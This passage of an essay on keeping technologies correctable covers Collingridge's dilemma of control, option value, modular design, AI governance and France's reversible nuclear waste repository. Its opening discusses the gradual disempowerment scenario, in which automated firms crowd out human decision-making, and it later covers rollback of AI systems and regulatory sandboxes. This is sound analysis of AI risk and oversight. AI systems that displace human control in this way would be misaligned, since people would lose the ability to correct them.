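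Competition could drive the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an earlier account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate their own work to become faster and then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies, because those also reply faster. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would slow its partners down and lose their business. It would be much like a pedestrian in Los Angeles, and automation would have a radical monopoly over taking part in the economy.

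The most serious objection uses the argument's own premises. Jedlička points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Yet some also expect AI to erode the economic and political systems around it, which makes a general collapse more likely. Advanced AI needs chips, electricity and investment, all of which depend on a fairly peaceful world. If automation impoverishes large numbers of people or sets governments against one another, it may cut off its own supplies long before institutions can do without people. Workers who lose their jobs early will also still be able to vote, and the institutions will still need most of their fellow citizens.

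This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but a collapse or a war would interrupt progress without giving ordinary people more control. The objection is reassuring only if people resist while they still have something to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues could add that people may not notice in time, for the reasons Illich gave in discussing cars.

The cancelled algorithms suggest a different reply, since the people Robodebt pursued had little to withhold and still won in court. It is uncertain whether courts would keep protecting people the state no longer needed. The nearest comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. Several Gulf monarchies have used that revenue to avoid taxing their citizens or giving them much say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it has also continued to tax its citizens heavily.

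## Making decisions that can be corrected

Illich thought people usually recognise a radical monopoly only after they have lost the means to escape it. A few years later Collingridge made a similar point about harmful technologies in general, and concluded that planners should choose projects whose failure they could tolerate. In this section, reversal means changing or abandoning a system after it turns out to be a mistake, but not undoing the harm already done, which may be impossible.

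### The dilemma of control

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge argues that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem he calls the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, other systems have been built around it, and "control has become costly and slow".

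Collingridge's example is the car. As Croy (1996) summarises it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the effects, but changing the car is very hard.

People in 1908 foresaw more than this suggests. By 1903 the belief that cars would soon replace horses was commonplace (Flink, 2010). British politicians were already arguing about the dust cars raised from unsealed roads. In a House of Lords debate on 29 July 1908, a speaker mentioned what roadside cottagers suffered on Sunday afternoons, their only holiday (UK Parliament, 1908). A Royal Commission had suggested changing the structure of cars, treating the roads or regulating speed. On 20 July, the MP Harold Cox had asked the government to consider banning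 from public roads any car that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on the level (UK Parliament, 1908).

Over the following years road authorities dealt with the dust mainly by tarring the roads, which also made fast driving more comfortable and helped cars to spread. People had noticed this harm early, but it was one that a cottager could see from her window. Nobody could have objected to leaded petrol in 1908, because researchers at General Motors did not discover its advantages until 1921. Governments did eventually ban it, but this took a century, and children breathed the lead in the meantime. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

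Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation to see where the dilemma was most severe. He points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, so chemists can predict much of its exhaust without knowing who will buy the engine. Regulators have had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new. Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s how car exhaust formed smog over Los Angeles, and in the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In both cases, people were already using the product on a huge scale.

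Parson also describes civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, although engineers could not calculate every way they might fail. A fairly small number of competent organisations ran them and built in several layers of protection. He admits that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are very rare. He puts AI among the harder cases, because the term covers many different capabilities and the harm depends heavily on how people use them. Parson wrote in 2016, and the term now covers even more, from software that marks polyps to chatbots that people treat as friends.

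### Why Collingridge gives up on prediction

Collingridge thinks that attempts to escape the dilemma by getting better at foreseeing harm will fail, though most attempts have taken this route and Parson's easier cases suggest it could work. The usual method is to list the possible outcomes of a decision, give each a probability and a value, and choose the option with the best average. Planners can't complete this list for a new technology, so they are doing what Collingridge calls deciding under ignorance. A planner in 1908, for example, could not have given leaded petrol even a low probability, because the idea would never have occurred to her.

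Collingridge takes his answer from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory but can make progress by finding its errors. He likewise argues that nobody can show in advance that a decision about technology is right, so planners should expect to be wrong and make their mistakes easy to find and correct. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply.

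Suppose a council has to choose between a bus route and a tramway for a new housing estate. Under either plan, ticket sales will show within weeks if few residents use the service. Moving the buses to another street requires a new timetable and some new stops, while moving the tramway means digging up the road. The expense of correcting a mistaken decision is called the control cost. The buses also give the council more flexibility, since it can reroute them, run fewer or sell them. The bus plan is also fairly insensitive to error, because a month of empty buses makes little difference to the result over twenty years. If the council cannot estimate the control cost, Collingridge advises it to prefer the option with the lower fixed cost, so that it will lose less if it has to abandon the service.

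He admits that flexibility is usually expensive. A full tram needs one driver, while buses carrying the same passengers would need several, so the council might pay extra wages every day for flexibility it never uses.

The hardest part of correcting a decision is often discovering the mistake. Cancers caused by asbestos typically appear twenty years or more after exposure, so a builder who stopped using it as soon as doctors raised the alarm would still have been decades late. The people who look for mistakes may also have reasons not to find them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem. Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, worked for the company that made a lead additive, and his findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted experts on opposing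 sides to criticise one another openly, and to keep doing so long after a technology had become established.

### The hedging circle

A mistaken forecast can also go unnoticed because acting on it makes it come true. Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity, and planners think it will need between 105 and 125 in ten years. They regard a shortage as a disaster and spare capacity as a minor waste, so they build for 125. Once the power stations exist, extra electricity costs little to produce, so the electricity company promotes cheap electric heating. Households install it, and demand rises to 120. The planners conclude that their forecast was about right and start the next one from 120.

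Collingridge calls this the hedging circle. If the planners had built for 110 and spent the difference on insulating houses, demand might have stayed near 110, and that forecast would have looked right too. They never find out, because they consider only the cost of supplying too little. The circle is particularly hard to escape when a country has one main way of generating power, since planners then respond to every possible shortage by building more of the same.

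High forecasts of demand do not always fulfil themselves. In the early 1970s American electricity companies expected demand to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year. After the oil crisis of 1973 it grew less than half as fast, and the companies cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors. A high forecast fulfils itself only if customers use the extra supply built to meet it, and these customers did not use enough. Forecasts of demand for data centres could still fulfil themselves if the owners gave AI away to fill spare capacity and then took the heavy use as proof of demand.

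### What flexibility is worth

Croy, an American philosopher who broadly sympathises with Collingridge, argues that Collingridge's advice is useless without the prediction he rejects. To choose the option that is easiest to correct, a developer has to know what it will cost to watch for errors and correct them. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring that pollution. The developer also has to decide how much of her budget to spend on correction. Knowing that there will be mistakes isn't enough to decide this, because they may be rare or trivial.

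Collingridge partly answered this in a later book, where he argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen around it. The council can see that bus routes are easier to move than tram tracks without knowing why it might want to move them. But it still can't tell from this whether the flexibility is worth what it would have to give up.

Some figures make the disagreement clearer. A rigid system costs 100 to build and another 80 to correct if it proves to be a mistake. A flexible one costs 115 to build but only 10 to correct. If *p* is the probability that the system will need correcting, the average costs are

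- rigid: 100 + 80*p*
- flexible: 115 + 10*p*

They are equal when 70*p* = 15, which makes *p* about 21 per cent.

| Chance of needing correction | Rigid system | Flexible system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 115 |
| 10% | 108 | 116 |
| 21.4% | 117.1 | 117.1 |
| 40% | 132 | 119 |
| 100% | 180 | 125 |

Croy is right that flexibility is a waste of money if mistakes are unlikely enough. But the buyer only needs to know whether the chance of a mistake is clearly above or below about one in five, not the exact probability or what will go wrong. She may be able to judge this from the record of similar projects. If most comparable computer systems have needed major changes within five years, she should probably buy the flexible one.

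She could also decide without using probabilities. If she buys the rigid system and has to correct it, she will have spent 55 more than she needed to. If she buys the flexible one and never has to correct it, she will have wasted 15. A cautious buyer who wants to minimize her largest possible regret will therefore choose the flexible system. This only partly answers Croy's claim that someone in complete ignorance might as well choose at random, because she still needs rough figures for the cost of correction. An engineer can supply them for a tramway, but nobody in 1908 could have supplied them for a country once it had rebuilt its towns around the car.

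Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open, because every decision closes some options and opens others. A tram route is harder to change than a bus route, but it may persuade developers to build flats and shops along the line, which a bus route would not. He says counting options is pointless because there are always practically infinitely many. Only the desirable ones matter, and people have to predict which those will be.

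This is a good argument against counting, but Collingridge doesn't need to count. He could instead compare the costs of switching from each choice to the other. A council that starts with buses can lay tram tracks later and sell the buses. One that starts with a tramway and then wants buses loses most of what it spent. If the two plans otherwise look about equally good, this is a reason to start with buses, whichever plan the council eventually prefers.

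### When it pays to wait

Economists had already found a way to value keeping an option open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on irreversible decisions, such as building over a natural area. Their analyses used probabilities, which Collingridge later rejected. They showed that if useful information may arrive later, comparing average benefits makes the irreversible choice look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the chance to act on that information. Economists call the value of that chance the option value, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

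Suppose a government is considering damming a valley. The dam would bring a benefit of 1 in its first few years. After that it would bring either a further gain of 6 or a loss of 4, with equal odds, depending on how quickly silt fills the reservoir. The expected benefit of building now is 1 + (6 − 4)/2 = 2. That is better than never building, so a government that compared only these two options would build the dam.

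But suppose a survey of the river will settle the question within those first few years. The government could wait, give up the early benefit of 1, and build only if the survey is favorable. Half the time it gains 6 and half the time it gains nothing, for an average of 3. If engineers could design a dam that the government can remove at no cost, building at once would be better still.

| Choice | Good news | Bad news | Average |
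|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way back | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| Wait for the survey | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Build now, and remove it if the news is bad | 7 | 1 | 4 |

These figures also show how much the government should pay for reversibility. A removable dam would be worth up to 2 more than a permanent one if the government had to build now, but only 1 more than waiting. Engineers who call flexibility essential may forget that delay can provide much of the benefit for less money.

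The size of the possible gain doesn't affect whether the government should wait. If the news is good, it collects the 6 under either plan. Waiting gives up an early benefit of 1 to protect against a loss of 4, which is worthwhile if the chance of bad news is above one in four. Describing how wonderful an irreversible project may turn out to be is therefore a weak argument for speeding it up, provided the benefits will still be available later.

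Sometimes waiting does too much harm. Delaying a good vaccine causes deaths that no later decision can reverse. In the example, the government would do better to build now if waiting did damage of more than 1. Croy makes a similar point about the search for an AIDS treatment, where a slower and more flexible approach might have been less reasonable. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that climate change presents the same difficulty for Collingridge, who wanted societies to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps.

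Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning also depends on being able to learn about a project before starting it. A survey can measure a river's silt before anyone builds a dam, but a company may be able to learn how people will use a new product only by letting them use it. If the government learned nothing by waiting, it would lose the early benefit and face the same gamble later, worth 1 on average. Building at once, worth 2, would then be better.

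A small trial that people can stop may solve this problem. If the trial costs almost nothing and always shows whether the project is sound, it is worth 3, the same as waiting for the survey. Few trials are that reliable. Suppose a trial passes every sound project but detects a bad one only with probability *d*. Going ahead only if the project passes then has an average value of 3 − 2(1 − *d*), or 1 + 2*d*. Even ignoring the trial's cost, this is better than acting at once only if the trial would catch more than half of bad projects.

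A small trial of the car would have missed some of its harms. A few hundred cars around Los Angeles would have produced dust, noise and some accidents, but no smog, which forms only when a great many cars pollute the same air. Other effects that depend on scale, such as the closing of local shops, would not have appeared either. A trial can therefore miss the very harms that would later be hardest to reverse. Expanding in stages, and pausing after each one to look for new effects, reduces this danger, though each stage also gives more people a reason to continue.

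### Keeping a corrigible alternative

Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He would make sure that at least some of the alternatives under development are corrigible, rather than requiring every technology to be. When people know very little about a technology, he recommends pursuing several designs and concentrating on the best ones as evidence accumulates. He notes that what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car.

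Croy applied this to educational software. In the 1980s and 1990s, some developers were building expert systems to take over teachers' decisions, and one system eventually replaced the graduate assistants who had been assessing students' work. Others were building tools that gave teachers information and left the decisions to them. Croy thought the second kind was easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to unfamiliar situations and sometimes learn from a single case. He wanted funding for these tools to match the effort going into automation, along with early monitoring of effects on test results and on things like privacy and cooperation.

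The main advantage of the compromise is that it requires less foresight. But an alternative that nobody uses will not stay available for long. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each extra user of the leading option makes it harder for its rival to win the next one. A government that wants a real alternative must keep people using it, training in it and repairing it; archived plans are not enough. Since 2021, Sweden, where most people pay electronically, has required its largest banks to provide cash services. The rule helps people withdraw banknotes but did not oblige shops to accept them, so cash may remain available but be hard to spend.

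Human skill needs the same attention. The tools Croy prefers can be corrected because teachers can overrule them, but teachers can do this well only if they have kept their own judgement in practice. The Polish colonoscopy study is not conclusive, but it suggests that software may weaken experts' ability to work without it, even when it only advises them.

An alternative that is easy to correct also doesn't protect people from harm caused by the rigid system running beside it. Wind farms make it easier for a country to close a nuclear power station, but they don't help people who lived near one that has already melted down. Croy recognises that when people can reliably predict a serious danger, they have a direct reason to develop the technology slowly and keep it easy to correct.

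### Who may demand a correction

So far the council, the buyer and the government have each decided for themselves whether something was a mistake. Collingridge wanted technology to serve people whom decision-makers usually leave out, but Genus and Stirling point out that he does not say how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how they could influence a decision when others have far more power.

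This changes the calculation as well as the politics. Suppose that a mistaken system does 10 units of damage a year to its neighbours, and that the rigid system takes five years to correct and the flexible one takes one. A mistake now costs 130 with the rigid system, 80 for the owner and 50 for the neighbours, but only 20 with the flexible one. If everyone's costs count, the flexible system is cheaper on average once the chance of a mistake passes about 14 per cent. For the owner, who pays nothing for the damage to neighbours, the threshold is still 21 per cent. Between these figures she will choose the rigid system because it is cheaper for her on average, although it costs more once the neighbours' losses are included.

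In his last book on the subject, Collingridge suggested that different interest groups should share power and each hold a veto. A veto would help the neighbours stop a bad project before it started. But once the system was running, its owner could veto any correction. A rule that let any affected group force a review, but let no single group prevent a change, would suit his purpose better.

The dilemma of control makes it hard to decide who belongs to those groups, because people who can't foresee a technology's harms can't foresee all its victims. In 1908, an official listing the people affected by cars would have included the cottagers, and probably the horse dealers, but not the children who would later breathe lead. Consulting people at the start is useful, but people also need to be able to demand a correction when they discover, perhaps decades later, that a system has harmed them.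 Genus and Stirling conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is through democracy. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which institution a particular person should turn to. Democracy alone may also not be enough, since the cottagers of 1908 already had a parliament that discussed the dust from cars.

### Applying the idea to AI

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, extends this line of thought to AI systems that keep learning after release. He gives a further reason to distrust prediction. Sometimes designers lack knowledge they could in principle have had, but sometimes testing before release cannot settle the question because the outcome depends on what users later do and how the system adapts to them, so the facts do not exist yet.

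Van de Poel therefore proposes requirements for how an AI system may change over time, which he calls meta-values. They include reversibility, transparency and accountability, and he wants designers to build them in so that the system cannot change them as it learns. A system could store copies of itself as it develops, so that its operators can go back to an earlier one. The operators would also need to be able to find out how and why the system changed, or the same change could happen again. He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off this list, even though he considers them important, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on the situation and may change.

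He also wants designers to leave room for people to intervene and to use a system in ways its makers did not plan. Engineers often restrict this freedom for good reasons. For example, a chainsaw with a lock-out switch will not run unless the user holds it properly, and he would not want to loosen that restriction. But for AI, he thinks the extra freedom will often be worth some additional misuse.

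Stored copies can greatly reduce the control cost, but they do little to help anyone discover a mistake. For example, a benefits office might use a model that learns from its caseworkers' decisions and slowly begins to flag more claims from one district. Restoring last January's copy might take an afternoon, but noticing the change might take a year, and families whose payments stopped during that year would still have missed their rent. Van de Poel asks that people be able to reverse a system's development, but considers it unrealistic to demand the same for all of its consequences.

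His proposal fits some AI systems better than others. Most large language models do not change their own parameters while people use them. Instead, the developer releases a new version and decides whether the old one stays available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Whether users can reverse such a change depends less on the software's design than on who has the right to insist on the earlier version.

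Van de Poel thinks societies should treat the introduction of AI as an experiment, with rules and institutions to keep it responsible. The European Union's AI Act provides for one such institution, the regulatory sandbox, where developers train and test a system under official supervision before they put it on the market. The authorities can suspend the test if they find a serious risk to health, safety or rights. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues present the Act as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), partly because it provides for these sandboxes. The Act as passed required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, and Spain had already opened one.

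Like the small, reversible trial in the dam example, a sandbox can miss effects that appear only at scale. A supervisor may well find that a recruitment program marks down women, because that can show up in a few hundred applications. She is much less likely to discover that, when most employers in a country use the same program, the same people fail to get an interview anywhere.

The timing of the law is also a problem. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives regulators time to learn and companies time to prepare, but it also lets companies sell more systems that the rules may not reach. Under the Act as passed, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change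 the design, although those that public authorities use must comply eventually. The exemption therefore gives makers a reason to avoid changing the design.

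## Building systems from small, separable parts

Several writers have tried to explain why some systems, like the council's buses, are easier to change than others, like its tramway. Most point to the size of the units and how tightly the parts depend on one another. If a system consists of many small, weakly connected units, people can change and understand it one piece at a time. Reversal here means changing or removing part of a system and, for buried waste, retrieving it. The people who need to understand a system are usually those who have to repair it or live beside it.

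### Proposals for smaller technology

Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that two kinds of technology have coexisted since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mostly on human skill and animal energy, and the farmer or craftsman stays in charge even when he uses machines. It can't achieve much, but it needs little and exists almost everywhere, so people can adapt it and recover quickly when something goes wrong. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of labourers, soldiers and officials into what Mumford saw as machines with human parts. These could build on a huge scale, but they broke down when communications failed or a link in the chain of command was missing. He thought automation had removed much of this weakness by replacing people who might disobey.

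Lewis Mumford believed that people accept modern, centrally controlled technical systems because they get a "magnificent bribe" of food, transport, medicine and entertainment. In return, they must want only what the system supplies. He proposed cutting the system back until people could intervene in it and use it for their own purposes, for example by redesigning cities for walkers.

His history makes small technology look freer than it often was. In the fourteenth century an abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' handmills so that they would have to pay to use his watermill. The watermill was small, local and easy to understand, but the tenants had no say in how the abbot ran it.

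Lovins, in *Energy Strategy*, a 1976 article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, gave engineers more definite criteria. He called an energy technology "soft" if it met five conditions:

- It runs on renewable flows such as sunlight, wind and vegetation.
- It is one of many different and individually modest sources, each suited to its circumstances.
- It is flexible, and people can understand and use it without specialised skills.
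- Its scale and location match the need it serves.
- The quality of its energy matches the task. Warming a room by a few tens of degrees, for example, does not require electricity from a reactor.

Lovins's condition about understanding is close to Winner's rule on intelligibility, but less strict. Lovins also had a political reason for it. He wrote that people who depend on a national grid depend on a remote technical elite "who have probably never heard of you", whereas a plumber who mends sinks could also mend a solar heater.

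He argued that small systems could be cheaper too. He estimated that roughly half of an American electricity bill went to fixed distribution costs, such as cables, meters and offices. Small units also take less time to build, so their owners pay less interest and rely less on long-range forecasts of demand. He also suggested designing systems so that people could change their minds later. A neighbourhood that heats its houses from a shared hot-water tank can warm the tank with coal at first, and later with solar collectors or waste heat from a factory, without replacing the pipes.

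Lovins's forecasts had mixed success. Official projections put American energy use in 2000 at 130 to 170 quadrillion British thermal units. Lovins sketched a path to about 95, and the actual figure was about 99. He also sketched a country running almost entirely on soft technologies by 2025, but in that year fossil fuels still supplied roughly four-fifths of its energy. He listed cheap solar cells among the "exotic" methods his plan did not need, and they have since become one of the most successful small energy technologies. He thought large power stations would use up the money and skills that soft technologies required, so a country had to choose between them. China has since built coal plants, reactors and solar farms at the same time, which suggests the choice is less strict than he believed.

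Collingridge's signs of inflexibility apply beyond energy. Genus and Stirling list them as large units, long lead times, high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An owner can't scale back a large unit such as a dam by a tenth, as she could a fleet of buses. With long lead times, planners may commit to more units before they have learned anything from the first. High capital cost means that the owner spends most of the money before seeing any results, so stopping saves little. Specialised infrastructure adds to the loss because the owner can't easily put it to another use.

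Collingridge found these signs in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, high-rise blocks built from factory-made panels and the American space shuttle. NASA began developing the shuttle in 1972 and first flew it in 1981. NASA never had more than four orbiters in service at once, yet the government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on them. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the remaining shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months, and the country had few other rockets.

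### The two watchmakers

The American social scientist Herbert Simon had earlier studied how the parts of a system fit together, which Collingridge's signs barely cover. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first joins ten parts into a unit that holds together, then ten of these into a larger unit, and finally ten larger units into a watch, making 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

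Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the telephone will ring while either man is adding a piece. Their chances of finishing an assembly without interruption are

- Tempus: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000
- Hora: 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent

A call costs Tempus about 100 pieces' work on average, and costs Hora about five. If *p* is the chance of a call and an assembly has *n* pieces, the average number of pieces a watchmaker has to add before he finishes it, including those he loses, is

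((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

Tempus must place about 2.3 million pieces, on average, to finish a watch. Hora must place about 10.6 for each assembly, or 1,174 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon roughly estimated 4,000 times, because he counted only five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten pieces.

The advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings.

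| Chance of a call at each piece | Pieces Tempus adds | Pieces Hora adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

Hora's method requires 110 extra joins, so Tempus is faster when calls are rare. Hora is faster once the chance of a call passes about one in 5,000. Separable parts, like the flexible system in Croy's dispute with Collingridge, use more resources than they save if trouble is rare enough.

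Simon used his story about building watches to explain why nature contains so many systems with parts inside parts, but the same reasoning applies to repair. Suppose a customer brings back a watch with one broken part, and removing it undoes every assembly that contains it. Tempus has to put all 1,000 pieces together again, even if nobody interrupts him. Hora has to rebuild only the small unit, the larger unit around it and the final assembly, a total of 30 pieces.

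### Why separation helps understanding

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the connections between its main parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will soon be about equally warm, while the rooms will take much longer to reach the same temperature.

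If every cubicle stores the same amount of heat per degree, the temperature *T* of cubicle *i* changes according to

d*Tᵢ*/d*t* = sum over *j* of *rᵢⱼ* (*Tⱼ* − *Tᵢ*)

Here *rᵢⱼ* measures how easily heat passes between cubicles *i* and *j*. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. For example, two adjacent rooms might have two cubicles each, so that every cubicle has one neighbour in its own room and one through the wall. If *r* is 1 per hour within a room and 0.01 per hour through the wall, a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves in about 21 minutes, and a difference between the rooms halves in about 35 hours.

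In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the other rooms affect it, but only through their overall temperature. After the first few hours, an engineer needs only one thermometer per room to follow the whole building. If one room suddenly turns cold, she can start by looking for the cause there.

A benefits office could use separate steps to check income, check residence and calculate the payment. A claimant who lost money could then ask which step had changed and dispute it. This would be harder if a single trained model took in all her details at once and returned a score.

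Simon admits that separable systems may seem common partly because people fail to notice or understand other kinds. A system can also have standard parts without being separable. Builders assembled Ronan Point, a new tower block in east London, from identical pieces, but its wall panels, like the parts of Tempus's watches, depended on one another to stay in place. When a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor blew out one panel in May 1968, a whole corner of the building collapsed and four people died.

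### What the evidence on unit size measures

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies of very different sizes. They call a technology granular if its units are small, cheap and numerous, like solar panels, and lumpy if its units are large and expensive, like nuclear power stations. They plotted each technology as a point, with unit cost or size against another property. The table gives *R*², the share of each property's variation between technologies that unit cost or size accounts for in a simple fit.

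| Technologies with smaller or cheaper units tend to | *R*² |
|---|---|
| wear out sooner | 0.80 |
| have fewer component parts | 0.77 |
| get cheaper faster as production grows | 0.33 |
| spread faster from 1 to 50 per cent of their market | 0.22 |

The relationship with lifetime matters most for reversal, because sunk capital discourages an owner from switching only until the equipment wears out. But the figure measures only how often owners have the chance to switch. A householder whose gas boiler fails in January will probably buy another one, because the pipes are already there and the family needs heat quickly. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that rapid replacement may leave the larger system intact. They also say there is no standard measure of the lock-in that institutions and habits cause.

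The number of parts is a poor guide to how easy a system is to understand or repair, since Hora's watches have as many parts as Tempus's. Faster spread helps a country trying to cut emissions quickly, but it may make the dilemma of control worse. The relationship is weak in any case.

Wilson and colleagues also examined cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. Investment risk tended to rise with the size of hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants and to fall with the size of solar and wind plants. A large solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so a crew that has installed the first hundred knows how to install the rest. The size of the repeated unit therefore seems to affect investment risk more than the size of the project.

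Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has compared many more types. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report average cost overruns of 1 per cent for solar power, 13 per cent for wind, 75 per cent for hydroelectric dams, 120 per cent for nuclear power and 238 per cent for nuclear waste storage. This ranking fits the case for small units well, but it measures how accurately planners predict the cost of building something, not the cost of giving it up. Roads overran by only 16 per cent on average, yet they are very hard to remove. Computing projects overran by 73 per cent, although software is often fairly easy to change.

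None of these figures measures reversibility directly. To measure it, researchers would have to record what it took to withdraw systems of different sizes and what the people who relied on them lost. Individual cases suggest that size matters. Workers are still dismantling Berkeley, a British nuclear power station that closed in 1989, while a crew can take down a solar farm in months.

### What small units cost, and what they leave fixed

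Large units are often cheaper to run or produce more for the same money. Doubling the length of a wind turbine's blades quadruples the area they sweep, which is one reason manufacturers have built ever larger turbines. Genus and Stirling describe the choice of unit size as a trade-off between flexibility and these economies of scale. That choice is not always available. Wilson and colleagues know of no small-unit substitute for long-distance flights or for steel and cement manufacturing.

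Many small units also need coordination. A rooftop solar panel is fairly simple, but a grid with a million of them may need software that tracks supply and demand moment to moment. Wilson and colleagues warn that the detailed data this requires creates security and privacy problems. Each unit may then be easy to understand while the system that connects them becomes another example of what Winner called concealed complexity. The company that runs the software may be as remote from householders as the elite that worried Lovins.

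Even without such software, small units have to fit the infrastructure they share. IIASA (2020), the Austrian research institute where several of Wilson's co-authors worked, notes that heat pumps need electricity networks and electric cars need charging stations. In the same piece, co-author Nuno Bento says that small-scale innovations are "not a panacea". Owners can replace any single unit with one that fits the same connection, but this requirement makes the connection itself very hard to change, which is a form of lock-in.

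On the internet, for example, anyone can replace their own computer without consulting anyone else, but all the computers need a common address format. The original format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement in the 1990s, but nearly thirty years later only about half of Google's users connect with it, mostly because of the need to keep serving people who still use the old format. Designers who want a system to stay changeable should therefore take more care over the connections between parts than over the parts themselves.

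The car is a harder case for those who favour small units. A factory can build one quickly and a household can sell one within days. The car clearly shows only one of Collingridge's signs, dependence on specialised infrastructure (roads and fuel). In Wilson and colleagues' data on how fast technologies spread, cars spread unusually slowly for such a cheap unit, because roads and social life had to change around them. Lovins, like Illich, observed that much of the resulting travel is involuntary.

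Simon's account of the building helps explain this. In the short run, a driver can repair or sell her car almost independently of everyone else's, but in the long run she has to live with the combined effects of all the cars, such as smog and closed shops. Small, separable units make individual mistakes easy to correct, but correcting the harm they cause together may still require a collective decision.

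### A nuclear waste repository that has to be reversible

France is trying to apply some of these ideas to a project that shows all of Collingridge's signs. It plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste about 500 metres down in clay, on the border between the Meuse and Haute-Marne departments. French law requires the repository, called Cigéo, to be reversible, even though building and filling it would take more than a century and the tunnels would have no other obvious use.

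The meaning of that requirement has changed. According to Global Chance (2024), a French association that publishes on energy policy, the original condition was that people should be able to remove buried waste easily, and later governments and laws kept it. A 2016 law defines reversibility more broadly, as the ability of successive generations either to continue the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. This includes retrieving containers already underground, but only by methods and for a period consistent with the plan for running and closing the site. The licence must guarantee reversibility for at least a hundred years, and only a new law can authorise final closure.

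People therefore have to be able to stop digging, change the design of later sections and take containers back. Andra, the agency responsible, would build the repository gradually to leave room for such changes, according to IGEDD's *Demande d'autorisation de création du centre de stockage de déchets radioactifs Cigéo*, an opinion from the state's environmental inspectorate. Andra would begin with an industrial pilot phase. *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), from ANCCLI, the national association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, describes the next steps. Andra reports on the pilot, the safety authority and a scientific commission comment, and a parliamentary office evaluates the results. The government then presents a bill that adapts the conditions of reversibility, and the safety authority authorises full operation. No other French nuclear facility has to return to Parliament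 in this way after receiving its licence, according to a note from ANCCLI (2025).

Keeping the waste retrievable conflicts with the reason for burying it. Once workers have filled and sealed the tunnels, the clay should contain the waste without anyone's help, even if the French state no longer exists. Open tunnels need ventilation, drainage, maintenance and guards, all of which a fire or a war could interrupt. Each seal makes the waste safer from neglect but more expensive to retrieve, though a determined society could always dig a new mine to reach it. The 2016 law partly resolves the conflict by allowing reversibility only as far as it is compatible with protecting people and the environment.

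A legal promise to keep waste retrievable can also fail in practice. In 1997 officials authorised StocaMine, a store for toxic industrial waste in an Alsatian potash mine, on the basis that operators could remove the waste later. A fire broke out in 2002, and the surrounding salt slowly squeezed the tunnels. Workers later removed about 2,000 tonnes, mostly waste containing mercury, and the state decided to seal in the remaining 42,000 or so. Cigéo's clay also presses on its tunnels over time, so keeping containers retrievable for a century depends on linings, equipment and trained staff as well as on the law.

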